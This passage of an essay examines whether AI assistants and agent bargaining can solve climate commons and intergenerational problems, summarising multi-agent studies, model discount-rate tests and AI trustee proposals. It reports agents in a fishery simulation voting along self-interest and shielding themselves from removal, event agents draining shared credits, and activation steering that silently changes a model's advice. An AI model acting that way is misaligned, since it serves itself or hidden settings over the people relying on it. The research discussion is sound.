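If nine of the ten users sign, they do a little better than they would with no agreement, but the one who stays out does best, so everyone would like to be that user. If only eight sign, they do no better than with no agreement. Requiring all ten to sign removes the free ride but gives each user a veto. The last to sign knows that the other nine each stand to gain 1, so she can demand almost 9 for her signature. If two users try this at once, the deal may well collapse.

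To deal with holdouts, Krier proposes that when a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, the homeowners pool their assistants in a bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone receives the same price, so Krier thinks padding an entry only puts the sale at risk. That is true for most members, but the common price has to satisfy the most reluctant one, who can sometimes gain by padding. If three owners would accept 1, 1 and 7, each must be paid 7. A developer willing to pay 12 in total would refuse, although 9 would compensate all three. If the developer were willing to pay 24, the third owner would gain by entering 8. Krier would also tax people on whatever price they claim, which makes exaggeration expensive but requires somebody to collect the tax.

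The other danger is cheating. Once all ten have signed, each gains 3.5 by breaking her promise, and an obedient assistant will break it for her if she asks. The obedience that lets a user trust her assistant gives everyone else little reason to trust its promises. Even if the assistant refused, she could still book the flight herself.

Users can fix this with deposits. Each user gives 4 to a third party and loses it if she breaks her promise, so cheating leaves her 0.5 worse off. If the others catch only half of the cheats, the deposit has to exceed 7. Deposits can therefore be smaller when assistants monitor well. But somebody still has to hold the money, decide whether a user broke her promise, and pay out her deposit even if she objects.

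If the same ten people face the same choice every night, they may be able to sustain restraint without a third party. Each refrains as long as everyone has refrained so far, and after a single breach they all go back to acting. A cheat gains 3.5 once and loses 1 on every later night, so anyone who gives each night more than about 78 per cent of the weight of the night before does better by keeping to the agreement. Assistants would help by watching closely and never forgetting a breach. The arrangement fails if the users know which night is the last, or if a cheat leaves before the others retaliate, as people who pass harm to later generations always do.

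A provider could also build assistants that hold users to their conditional promises. Krier describes an assistant that follows its user's wishes within the provider's terms, which in turn must stay within the law. He expects competition to push providers towards ever more loyal assistants, which would discourage them from building assistants that refuse to help users break their promises. But users also benefit from a reputation for keeping promises, because without it the other nine will not sign. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on whether the other parties can tell an assistant that will hold its user to a promise from one that will let the user break it.

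### Who enforces the bargain?

Krier accepts that agents do not enforce the bargains they make. If a delivery company's assistant agrees to a fee and the company then refuses to pay, a court has to make it pay, and he calls this role of the state non-negotiable. He also discusses a problem he credits to the economist Daron Acemoglu, that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to abuse it later, because nobody outside can enforce a contract with the sovereign. Krier replies that public records of bargains would make going back on them more politically damaging.

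Every party at a climate summit is a sovereign, so this difficulty affects every promise made there. The American pledge at Copenhagen was public, but that did not protect it.

Who starts with the right also matters much more between countries. Emitters today mostly need nobody's permission, so on Coase's logic farmers in Bangladesh would have to pay drivers in Seattle to drive less. The farmers could afford very little, so the harm to them would count as small in the bargain. Krier recognizes that a poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash now. Krier would leave the starting rights to the courts and democratic politics, and give poor people vouchers for capable assistants. Those are reasonable answers within one country, but no legislature has authority over both the United States and Bangladesh to decide which of them holds the right.

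Bargaining also works badly when the parties disagree about how large the harm is. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, propose payments that depend on how far each party's action departs from the average and on a price tied to an outcome that everyone can observe. Suppose the price in the ten-user example is 4. If one user acts alone, the average is 0.1 acts per user, so she is 0.9 above it and pays 3.6, while each of the others receives 0.4. With this payment, acting costs her slightly more than it brings. The payments don't rely on assistants' reports of how much their users suffer, which could be exaggerated, but somebody still has to collect them.

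Charging for the use of a resource is easy when somebody controls access to it. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, now lets owners charge AI crawlers for each visit. Shahidi and colleagues cite this as a way to make market participants pay for the costs they impose on others. The code-hosting sites that crawlers overloaded have owners who can block any crawler that won't pay, but nobody can block an emitter from using the atmosphere.

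Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. They sort systems of agents by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern every agent. Several organisations may work under agreed rules, in which case each loses control over the whole. Or agents may interact on open infrastructure with no central authority, where most of the useful controls are beyond any single organisation's reach. The climate resembles the open case. The framework leaves out failures in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules, so it does not cover the user who books the flight by hand.

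### Agents that write their own laws

If no authority exists, perhaps agents could build one. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse*, tested this with a version of the GovSim fishery. Five agents fish a lake for up to 12 rounds. The fish left after each harvest double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 units a round, and any agent that falls short with no savings left drops out for good. The agents can talk, and in the governed runs any of them can propose a law, written as a short computer program. Software tests each proposal and shows the voters its effects. If a majority approves, the program runs automatically in every later round.

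Rehm varied how much the lake could support. At a capacity of 100, it yields up to 50 units a round, and the five agents need 35. In the harshest condition, capacity falls to 56 and the yield to 28, enough for four agents. In between, an early surplus just covers a later shortage. He ran eight models five times each in every condition and counted the runs that lasted all 12 rounds without an agent starving.

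With plenty of fish, that share rose from 52.5 per cent without laws to 75 per cent with them. After correction for the study's six comparisons, this gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.211). In the middle condition the share was 5 per cent with or without laws. In the harshest it was 0 without laws and 2.5 per cent (one run in 40) with them.

The agents often proposed laws that might have saved the group by removing members so that the lake could feed the rest, but then voted them down. Across all conditions, they passed 35.4 per cent of proposed catch limits but only 1.6 per cent of removals whose preview named the victim. Votes closely followed self-interest. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own bill 85 per cent of the time when the bill removed another agent, and 3 per cent when the preview showed it would remove Qwen itself. Obedient assistants would probably vote similarly, each backing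 any limit that fell mainly on other assistants' users.

Taking away the vote helped only a little. When one agent could enact laws alone, 15 per cent of runs in the harshest condition succeeded. Longer reasoning raised success to 27.5 per cent, always by removing members. Success also rose to 27.5 per cent when Rehm gave the group a treasury of 100 units at the start, and in ten of those eleven runs all five agents survived, because they could vote to share the money out. A climate agreement doesn't require removing anyone, but some people would have to give up their livelihoods. The treasury result suggests that such an agreement is much easier to pass when there is already a fund to compensate them, though filling that fund is itself a commons problem.

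Rehm then took one removal law and changed only when it would take effect. Voters approved it 8.3 per cent of the time when it would remove an agent at once and the preview named that agent, and 54.7 per cent when the removal came in a later round and the preview showed no victim. Two-thirds of those voting on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had not misread it. An agreement can apparently pass more easily if the harm comes later and falls on nobody in particular, as it does with people not yet born.

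The simulation enforced the laws throughout. Once a program was approved, it ran, and no agent could disobey it. The failures on the poor lake were therefore failures to agree. In the real world, the lack of an enforcer would be a further problem.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated a fishery where agents must punish one another themselves. After each harvest, an agent sees what a few others did and may fine one of them, at a cost to itself. Each agent then proposes a one-sentence norm, the group votes, and the winning norm applies in the next round. The researchers checked the design with simple rule-following agents, and cooperation faded once they switched punishment off in round 15. When they used language models instead, the models differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation.

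Paying to punish others contributes to the common good, so a selfish agent would rather someone else did it. That may be part of why OpenAI's o1-mini mostly free-rode even when it could join a pool with punishment.

### Sending an assistant to the meeting

The agents in these fisheries represent nobody, but in June 2026 the organisers of Edge Esmeralda, a month-long gathering in Northern California, gave participants personal agents to represent them. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes how 239 agents found events, answered questions and negotiated introductions between their users. They held 11,593 negotiating sessions, of which 82 per cent ended within two exchanges. Sessions that led to an accepted introduction took a median of 4.9 seconds, but getting both people to say yes took a median of 20 hours.

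For one decision, the organisers did not wait for participants to confirm the result. Participants created 82 AI personas, which divided a $10,000 community fund among 35 proposals based on what they estimated their owners would want. One owner said that the persona had voted "pretty much how I would have", while another had to correct a vote. Meanwhile, agents working for individual users used up the credits that paid for everybody's AI use. The agents were skilled at negotiating introductions, but they did not ration the credits.

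Cosmos Institute suggests that future agents could trade conditional commitments, such as hosting a dinner if at least six people want to come. This bargain is easier than the one the ten users face, because someone who wants the dinner gains nothing by promising to attend and then staying home. The promise needs enough people but no enforcement. The dinner is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma.

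Low and Duys's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes a different experiment, in which assistants deliberate. On Habermolt, a public platform, an agent interviews its user and then argues on the user's behalf. Agents propose statements of common ground, every agent ranks them, and the top-ranked statement wins. The procedure always produces a consensus, which turned out to be a weakness because it rewards bland statements that nobody objects to and nobody can act on. People can also game it by sending several agents or instructing one to take an extreme position. Delegates who want a climate text that everyone can sign face the same temptation to remove its substance.

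Users of Habermolt could correct what their agents had said, but Low and Duys found it very hard to get them to come back and do so. They warn that without these corrections, an agent comes to reflect the company that built its model, and everyone using that model begins to sound alike.

Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, give a reason this might happen even among people who care about the result. In their model, an agent voices a weighted average of its user's view and the AI's prior about people in general. The more a user tells the agent, the more her own view counts, but telling it takes effort. Two agents then settle on the average of the views they voice.

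Suppose Alice wants her town to cut emissions by 80 per cent and Bob wants 70, while the model's prior is 50. Alice explains enough that her agent gives her view half the weight and argues for 65. Bob sees that she is already pulling the decision his way and tells his agent nothing, so it argues for 50. They settle on 57.5, below what either of them wants. In the theory, people who agree tend to leave the explaining to each other, while people who disagree explain more, to stop the other side from pulling the decision away. The theory covers only two people and has not been tested in an experiment. If it is right, though, a group that broadly agrees on strong restraint could get a weak agreement because each member left the explaining to the others.

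### When all the assistants are copies

If many people use the same model, their assistants might cooperate more easily. Ten copies with identical instructions and information will tend to choose alike. A copy that knew this could reason that either all ten will act or all ten will refrain, and that refraining is better because each user gets 0 instead of minus 1. The copies could then all refrain without a contract. Decision theorists dispute this reasoning because one copy's choice does not cause the others'. If the other nine are going to refrain anyway, the tenth user still gains 3.5 when her assistant acts.

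It is unclear how much being copies of the same model helps. Some groups of copies always reached the target in the collective-risk game, but others drained the energy reserve. Fortune (2026) describes simulated societies, each run by a different model. The society run by Claude became a largely stable democracy without crime, while the one run by Grok recorded 183 crimes and died out within four days. These results are consistent with copies reproducing their model's habits, good or bad. To isolate the effect of being copies, researchers would have to compare groups of copies with mixed groups of equally cooperative models.

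Real users also give their assistants different instructions. Suppose delegates from an oil exporter and a low-lying island state use the same model. The two assistants may predict each other well and draft a shared text in seconds. But if each obeys its user, the exporter's assistant will argue for weaker limits and the island's for stronger ones, because sharing a model does not give the exporter a reason to sell less oil.

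Copies of the same model would agree most easily when neither government had told its assistant much. Both assistants would then argue from the same default assumptions, and their agreement would look like a compromise between two countries even though most of it came from the model's developer. A finance minister could fairly object that nobody had asked her, and with no one to enforce the agreement, her government could ignore it.

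## Do assistants make it easier to leave harm to later generations?

In the ten-user example, everyone harmed by an act is alive, so in principle all of them could join the bargain over it. Emissions also harm people not yet born, who cannot pay, punish, sign a contract or send an assistant. Gardiner thinks this makes the problem between generations harder to solve than a commons problem among the living.

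### Generations that never meet

In Gardiner's Pure Intergenerational Problem, generations that do not overlap decide in turn whether to overpollute. He makes two claims about them:

- **PIP1:** Almost every generation prefers the outcome in which all restrict pollution to the outcome in which all overpollute. Cooperation is collectively rational for most generations.
- **PIP2:** Each generation that has the power to choose prefers to overpollute, whatever the others do. Holding back is individually irrational for all of them.

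Suppose that polluting gives a generation 10 units of benefit and takes 15 from the next one. If every generation pollutes, the first ends at 10 and each later one at minus 5. If none does, they all end at 0. The later generations would prefer that nobody pollute, but the first would not, because no earlier generation harmed it. Each generation also gains 10 by polluting, regardless of what the previous one did, since it cannot recover any benefit it has already lost.

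In a prisoner's dilemma, every party would gain from an agreement and so has a reason to set one up. Here the first generation gives up 10 and gets nothing back. Gardiner argues that if it pollutes, the next generation has no reason to comply either, and cooperation fails in each generation in turn. In practice, every generation is in the first one's position, because it cannot undo what its predecessors did and only its successors gain from its restraint.

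More fundamentally, enforcement also fails because the first generation is dead by the time the second could fine it, refuse to trade with it or return a favour. Ten neighbours who don't trust each other can find someone to hold their deposits, even if doing so is a nuisance, but making bargaining easier doesn't let the second generation enforce an agreement against the first.

Gardiner adds that a generation that fails to act makes the problem worse as well as passing it on. Warming increases, and further investment in equipment that burns fossil fuel makes later cuts more expensive. When he wrote, emissions were growing by about 2 per cent a year, which adds 22 per cent to annual emissions in ten years and 35 per cent in fifteen. Emissions have since kept rising, but more slowly. An assistant that makes an oil well cheaper to plan adds to the problem, because the company that drills the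 well will want to use it for decades.

Delay can also harm people whom prompt action would have spared. Suppose warming already threatens generations A, B and C. If A does nothing, the damage may last long enough to reach D and E. In Gardiner's grimmest case, delay pushes generation D past a dangerous climate threshold, and D can protect itself only by emitting more, which harms generation F. D might have a claim to self-defence, and F might later have the same claim when it harms H. Generation A would then be responsible for leaving its successors with only harmful choices.

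### What a perfect bargain permits

Suppose the ten users consider a different activity. It benefits whoever does it by 6, harms each of the ten by 0.5, as before, and harms people born later by 10 in total.

| | One user does it | All ten do it |
|---|---|---|
| The ten living users together | +1 | +10 |
| People born later | −10 | −100 |
| Everyone | −9 | −90 |

When the flight was worth 4, easy bargaining kept the user at home because the other nine would have lost more than she gained. This time she gains 5.5 after her own share of the harm, and the other nine together lose only 4.5. They cannot offer her enough to stay home, so she flies. If all ten do the same, each ends at 1 instead of 0, and none of them has any complaint. Later people would have contributed up to 10 to stop each flight, but they could not take part in the bargaining.

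Perfect bargaining among people alive today therefore removes only the pollution that harms them more than it benefits them. Gardiner warns against mistaking this for a solution to the larger problem. Assistants could make that mistake easier by steadily producing agreements that are efficient for everyone who signed them.

Most people care somewhat about those who come after them, and with a binding agreement even slight concern can be enough to prevent harm to them. Suppose each of ten users counts a loss to later people at 2 per cent of an equal loss to herself. When she decides alone, she weighs her gain of 5.5 against 2 per cent of the 10 that later people would lose, which is 0.2, and goes ahead. When she considers an agreement that binds all ten users, she weighs the gain of 1 she would get if everyone went ahead against 2 per cent of the 100 that later people would lose, which is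 2, and prefers that everyone refrain. Any concern above 1 per cent is enough to make her want the agreement, but she would hold back alone only if she counted later people's losses at more than 55 per cent of her own.

Assistants that make agreements easier to reach could therefore help later people, provided they have information about the 2 per cent. A user who tells her assistant only her budget and her dates has not given it that information.

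Hauser (2025), in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence*, reviews evidence that this kind of concern is common. In a United Nations survey of 73,000 people, 80 per cent wanted their governments to take stronger action on climate change. Hauser points out that people can want this without giving anything up, but in an American experiment, participants who received $450 gave an average of $225 of it to a charity that fights climate change. They thought that 51 per cent of the other participants were willing to fight climate change. Donations rose when the researchers told them the true share, 62 per cent, and an assistant could easily supply that kind of fact.

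Concern may also depend on who is watching. Hauser cites an experiment in which some people were more willing to help the environment at their own expense when their own child was watching than when someone else was. A child may be watching when a parent books a family holiday at the kitchen table, but not when an assistant books it overnight.

### How soon the harm arrives

The argument depends on how much of the harm falls after people alive today have died. Gardiner based his account of delayed warming on studies published up to 2005, and later research has changed part of it. Ricke and Caldeira (2014, *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after a carbon dioxide emission*) estimated that warming typically peaks about 10 years after an emission, with a likely range of roughly 7 to 31 years. Warming from very large emissions takes longer to peak. Still, a thirty-year-old who takes a flight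 will probably live to see the peak of the warming it causes.

The estimates of committed warming in Gardiner's account assume that the concentration of carbon dioxide stays constant, which would require people to keep emitting at a lower rate. If emissions stop completely, oceans and plants continue to absorb carbon dioxide, which roughly cancels the warming still to come from the slow response of the oceans. In *Is there warming in the pipeline?*, MacDougall and colleagues (2020) compared models of this case. Fifty years after carbon dioxide emissions stopped, the average temperature change across the models was −0.07 °C, with individual models ranging from −0.36 to +0.29 °C.

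So the living have more reason to cut emissions than Gardiner's account suggests, because they would see the results. This could change the outcome of a bargain. If the activity in the example harmed each living user by 0.7 instead of 0.5, the total harm to them would be 7, more than the 6 it brings. Ten self-interested users with good assistants would then agree to stop, and later people would avoid a loss of 100 even though no one had considered them.

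Warming persists for centuries after it peaks, though, and sea level keeps rising long after temperatures stop rising. The thirty-year-old lives with the effects of her flight for perhaps fifty years, and other people live with them after that. Most of the harm still falls on later people, mainly because it lasts so long and not because it starts late. The newer science undermines the idea that people who act once the damage is visible will already be committed to much more warming. How much more they get depends mostly on what they emit from then on.

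Real generations also overlap, and Hauser points to work by the economist Antonio Rangel, who showed in 2003 that, under strong assumptions, self-interest alone can sustain cooperation between overlapping generations. The cooperation depends on tying a benefit for the old, such as a pension, to a benefit for the young, such as a clean environment. Workers pay for the pensions of people who looked after the environment because they expect the next generation to treat them the same way. Assistants could help sustain this cooperation by recording who did what.

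Freitas-Groff and colleagues (2024) tested overlapping generations in an experiment and found only limited evidence that self-interest maintained cooperation. Overlap helped, but through a mixture of altruism, expected reciprocity and other kinds of concern for others. Cooperation also depends on each generation believing that the next will continue it, and it protects people two centuries from now only if no generation in between stops.

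### Cutting emissions without sacrifice

In *Climate Matters* (2012), the philosopher and economist John Broome proposes a way round the problem that requires no sacrifice from people alive today. He argues that because emissions waste so much, the living could cut them, giving later people a better climate, and compensate themselves by leaving less of other things, such as buildings, machines and savings.

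In the example, giving up the activity costs the ten users 10 in total. If they also spend 12 that they were going to invest, they end up 2 ahead. Even if each unit they spend would have grown to 3 by the time later people received it, those people lose 36 but avoid a loss of 100, so they end up 64 ahead. Broome thinks it would be better still if the living made the sacrifice themselves, but he expects a plan that requires no sacrifice to have a better chance of being adopted.

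Gardiner replies in *The Threat of Intergenerational Extortion* (2017) that such schemes risk turning the present generation into a climate mafia. A gangster who takes money for not burning down a shop also leaves the shopkeeper better off than if he had burned it down. But he has no right to burn it down, so a burned shop is the wrong starting point for deciding what the shopkeeper owes him. Likewise, later people would be paying us to stop doing something we should not be doing anyway.

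Broome could answer that a later generation would prefer an unfair deal that leaves it 64 ahead to no deal at all, and that seems right. But the deal also has a practical weakness, because the ten users can spend the 12 and carry on with the activity. That leaves them 22 ahead and later people 136 behind, and an obedient assistant whose principals cared only about themselves would recommend it. The plan works only if something ties the spending to the cut. The living have no selfish reason to tie them together, and later people cannot insist on it.

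### What voting can do

Hauser, Rand, Peysakhovich and Nowak tested the same temptation in *Cooperating with the future* (2014). Groups of five people took turns drawing on a pool of 100 units, and each person could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next group only if the current group took no more than half; otherwise, every later group got nothing. Each group got the most for itself by emptying the pool.

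When people decided individually, they almost always destroyed the resource, mainly because a minority took far more than the pool could sustain. For example, if four people take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, they remove 60 units and leave nothing for anyone who comes after.

The researchers then let the groups vote. Everyone proposed an amount, and all five received the median proposal. In the same group of five, the median is 10, so the total is 50 and the pool refills. Groups that voted sustained the resource consistently. The vote let the majority restrain the few who wanted more, and it reassured people who would hold back only if others did. Voting worked only when the result bound everyone. According to Hauser, a later experiment found that voting sustains cooperation even when people do not know exactly where the threshold lies.

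Assistants that each draw from the pool for one user would reproduce the failure, because one of them would take the 20 its user wanted. If the same assistants cast their users' votes, they would reproduce the success with users who are no more generous, because the rules are different. Voting would still fail in a group whose median member wants 20. It also needs the authority that Gardiner finds missing between countries, because without it the most heavily polluting state can decline to be bound. The future generations in the experiment were also other participants, who were presumably easier to care about than people in 2226.

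Hauser's 2025 review separates two roles for AI in these games, and the evidence for them is very different. In one role, an AI plays under the existing rules. In the studies he covers, adding AI players did not substantially raise cooperation above the level people reach among themselves, and he found that this research had not yet covered dilemmas between generations. Delegation did raise cooperation in the collective-risk experiments described earlier, but there the agents played in place of people, not alongside them.

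AI can also help write the rules, and Hauser is more hopeful about this use. Koster and colleagues (2025) used data on people's behaviour in earlier games to train a system to share the returns from a common resource, then tested its rules on new human players. The rules rewarded people in proportion to their contributions when the resource was small and shared returns more equally as it grew. Groups sustained the resource better than they did under rules that people had designed.

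All those players belonged to one generation, so the rules could reward someone today for what she did yesterday. Between generations, the people who would give the reward do not exist yet. Hauser suggests substitutes such as central punishment administered by an AI, institutions whose members come from partly overlapping generations, and AI mediators between old and young. All of these depend on what the rule-maker is trying to achieve. A government that wants only what its present voters want will solve the commons problem well, but only among people now alive.

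Hauser also warns that each generation might use more and more energy running AI in a well-meant search for solutions, fail to find them, and leave later generations with a worse problem.

### Patience with a user's money

Many people will never tell an assistant how much the future should count, so its defaults may decide this. Researchers have measured how long a model will wait for more money, which looks like one relevant default.

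Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. They varied the larger sum, asked each question 20 times, and calculated the yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's choices, called its implied discount rate. The higher this rate, the less the model values later money. At 5 per cent, for example, a model would accept about $105.13 in a year instead of $100 today.

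The rates ran from 3.8 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newest models in the test came out in November 2025 and already have successors. Among them, Claude 4.5 Opus gave fairly patient answers, with a rate of 5.3 per cent, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave less patient ones, at 11.3 per cent. Over a one-month delay, Gemini's implied rate reached 24.8 per cent a year. Fish and colleagues also gave the user one of 36 different names, which made almost no difference, while the choice of model accounted for 97.9 per cent of the variation.

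Small differences in rates have large effects over the periods that matter for the climate. The table applies four of the measured rates to a loss of 10 fifty years from now.

| Model | Implied yearly rate | What a loss of 10 in fifty years counts for today |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.86 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.04 |

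Each act in the latest example benefits the living by 1 and harms later people by 10. Applying GPT-5 mini's rate to that harm would make the activity fail the test, while any of the other three rates would make it pass. Two ministries using different assistants could then get opposite advice about the same policy.

That calculation is a warning about misuse, not a prediction. Fish and colleagues tested delays of up to five years, and they say it is an open question whether the rates carry over to other settings. When they stated the interest rate that the user wanted, each of the 15 models they tested made choices consistent with it at least 94 per cent of the time, so a user who knows that the rate matters can set it in one sentence.

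Earlier models were less patient. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, gave nine models a choice between up to $1,000 immediately and $1,000 after a delay of between one month and 50 years. Only three were consistent enough to analyse, and all three discounted later money more steeply than people do. But Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that small models had discount rates three to eight times lower than those of human subjects.

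A model can also seem patient because it reasons poorly about time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and included a deadline in some prompts. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time, but their main test model, Qwen3-4B, still chose the larger one about half the time. Only leading commercial models, including Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, got 95 to 100 per cent of these questions right.

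A developer can also change a model's patience directly. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) compared the internal activity of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as it processed short-term and long-term answers. They then added or subtracted the difference while the model gave advice about money. Without steering, the model required a later payment to be about 2.7 times as large as an immediate one, on average across delays from an hour to ten years. Steering raised this to 8.3 in one direction and lowered it to 1.1 in the other. For a ten-year delay, the sums it required in the two cases differed more than 56-fold. A user who asked such an assistant whether to take the money now would see a short, confident answer but not the steering behind it.

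A perfectly patient model might still give no weight to the interests of later generations. The reasons for preferring money now mostly concern the person who receives it. In one trial, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 immediately over $105 a month later, explaining that the user might need cash in an emergency, that the payer might default, and that $5 was not worth the trouble of waiting. None of these is a reason to think that a death in a flood in 2150 matters less than one today.

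*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes another explanation, in which a model attributed its choice to an estimate of how impatient people usually are. Models can be wrong about their own reasoning, but if this explanation is right, the model was copying people's impatience about their own money. How steeply a society should discount harm to others is a different and much more disputed question.

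An assistant's patience affects only how it weighs its user's present against her own future. Suppose it does not discount at all, so that a loss to her in forty years counts as much as a loss today. It will count the full 0.5 that she loses from the activity, but she still ends up 5.5 better off, so the activity goes ahead. An assistant that pursues only her aims gives no weight to the 10 that later people lose unless she cares about that loss.

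A person can be impatient about her own money and still care about later generations. Someone who borrows at 20 per cent to repair her car may also plant oaks for people she will never meet. Tests that ask an assistant to choose between money now and money later vary only when the user gets paid, so they don't show how much weight it gives to people not yet born. To find that out, researchers would have to offer it a choice between $100 for its user now and a larger sum for a stranger born fifty years from now, and see how large the sum had to be before it chose the stranger.

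## Can an AI speak for people who are not yet born?

An AI assistant ordinarily acts for a living person, its principal, who can give it instructions and complain about the results. People not yet born can do neither, so they also cannot take part in any bargain. One proposed remedy is an AI assistant whose principal is future people.

Future people cannot give an AI assistant instructions, so someone alive has to write them, choose the model and decide when to switch it off. Strictly speaking, that person or body is the assistant's principal, and future people are only the subject of the instructions.

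Political theorists distinguish *delegates*, who follow the stated wishes of the people they represent, from *trustees*, who act on their own judgement of those people's interests. If a town's residents oppose a flood wall, a delegate votes against it, but a trustee who expects a flood may vote for it. The unborn have no stated wishes, so an AI could only be their trustee.

People have proposed three forms of AI trustee for those not yet born: a voice in a meeting, a personal message from the future, and a system that votes on long-term interests.

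### A voice in the meeting

Stanford PACS's *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?* summarises a proposal by Konstantin Scheuermann and Angela Aristidou, who use the term "AI Voice" for a system that speaks for those decision-makers leave out, such as future generations, animals and nature. They accept that the models are biased, and would limit the damage by involving experts in development, being open about how the AI is used and teaching the public about AI. These measures could catch many errors, but future people could not take part in them.

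The closest thing to a trial used AI to speak for absent people who are alive today. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) tested a tool at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how their university should cut its emissions. The idea came from an earlier assembly, where students had struggled to play assigned characters convincingly. In the new assembly, small groups spent half an hour drafting questions for a panel of experts while the tool transcribed their discussion. A language model then invented three people whom the decisions might affect, each with a job, an income, political leanings and a life story. The students picked one and read that person's objections and what the group had missed.

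The invented people were often local small-business owners or the university staff who would have to carry out the plans. One business owner complained that the students had talked a lot about advocacy and little about money. Several groups took up the point, and one asked the panel how smaller institutions could afford sustainable practices.

The students rated the tool most highly for starting discussion of missing perspectives. They thought less of the questions it wrote, which some found too general or had already listed themselves. One student feared that such a tool could stifle diversity by becoming a "poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices", and suggested that it list missing points instead of impersonating anyone. Others liked the life stories because they made the concerns feel real. The students also reported more empathy with people who disagreed with them, but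 they had spent the day in other discussions too, so Fulay and Roy do not attribute the change to the tool.

The worry that an AI's invented speaker will replace a real person is serious for small-business owners, because the organisers could have invited one. An invented resident of 2150 replaces nobody, because the organisers could not have invited a real one. But a real shopkeeper at the next assembly could say that the AI had got shopkeepers wrong, and no resident of 2150 can correct it in time.

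The trial also suggests that a tool for adding missing perspectives won't automatically represent future people. These students already cared about sustainability, so their discussion mainly lacked the view of people who would pay for it now. An organiser who wants to include the perspective of people living in 2150 has to ask the tool for it.

### A letter from 2050

A personal message might move people whom a status report does not. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, using a preregistered experiment, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. American parents with a child aged 15 or under received two pictures of life in 2050, one in which the public had supported a package of climate policies and one in which it had rejected them.

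A control group received both pictures as plain status reports. A second group received them as letters that GPT-4 wrote in the voice of an unnamed person living in 2050. Parents in the third group supplied their child's name, age, gender and location, and the model wrote the letters in that child's voice. In one example, Pat, aged 35, writes to "dad" from Boston about a wedding under trees that had not been planted in his time. In the darker letter, air-quality alerts have forced the wedding indoors.

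The parents then rated their support for the policy package from 1 to 7 and decided whether to give a 50-cent bonus to a reforestation charity. The table shows how the two letter groups differed from the control group, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two main outcomes.

| Outcome | Letter from a future person | Letter from the parent's own child |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern for people in 2050 | +0.63 | +0.54 |
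| Support for the policy package | −0.01 (−0.20 to 0.18) | −0.05 (−0.25 to 0.14) |
| Share who donated, in percentage points | +3 (−2 to 9) | +4 (−2 to 10) |
| How likely the good future seemed | −0.42 | −0.30 |

The letters made parents feel more for people in 2050 but didn't detectably change what they supported or gave. The results leave little room for a gain in policy support of more than a fifth of a point, though a modest effect on donations remains possible. Because the control group read a report about the same two futures, the experiment compares letters with a report and can't show whether either did better than nothing.

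The extra concern did not lead to more policy support. Across all the parents, each additional point of empathy went with about half a point more support, so the letters might have been expected to raise support by about 0.3. But the letters also made the good future seem less likely, and parents who thought it unlikely tended to support the policies less, which could have cancelled the gain. These are correlations from exploratory analyses, however. Parents who already favoured climate policy may have been more inclined to empathise with people in 2050, in which case raising empathy would not raise support.

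The researchers recruited 3,000 parents and kept 2,422 after checks for bots and inattention. They analysed only the 1,654 who clicked through and read both futures. That left 659 in the control group, 515 who had read a stranger's letters and 480 who had read their child's. If the three groups were about equal in size beforehand, roughly 82 per cent of the control group read both futures, against 64 per cent of the group given a stranger's letters and 59 per cent of the group given their child's.

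After the exclusion, the groups no longer differed by chance alone. Parents who finished two long letters were probably more patient, or more interested in the subject, than parents who finished two short lists. If that interest goes with support for climate policy, the exclusion should have made the letters look more effective, yet they still showed no effect. Powdthavee and colleagues had planned the exclusion in advance, and it suits a study of how letters affect people who read them. A government that posted such letters to every household would also have to consider the many people who stop halfway.

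Asking people to write a letter to future generations has had more success. Powdthavee and colleagues cite a study in 63 countries in which this was among the best ways of raising support for climate policy. A person who writes the letter has to imagine future people herself. If that is what changes her mind, having an AI write it for her would remove the benefit.

The letters also speak for people who already exist. A child who will be 35 in 2050 was ten in 2025 and can tell her father herself what she thinks of his car. The experiment therefore tested the easiest case, a known child about 25 years ahead. There would be even less information on which to base a letter from a stranger in 2200.

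### A trustee that votes

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two kinds of representative. They used GPT-4o to invent 100 American voters with detailed biographies, then had four models vote on behalf of each one. The votes covered ten contested issues, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, including the need to restrict carbon emissions.

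As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how good the voter's life would be if the proposal passed and if it failed, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. Some prompts asked for a score for each five-year period over 30 years, while others asked only for a short-term and a long-term score. The researchers then varied the weight given to the later scores.

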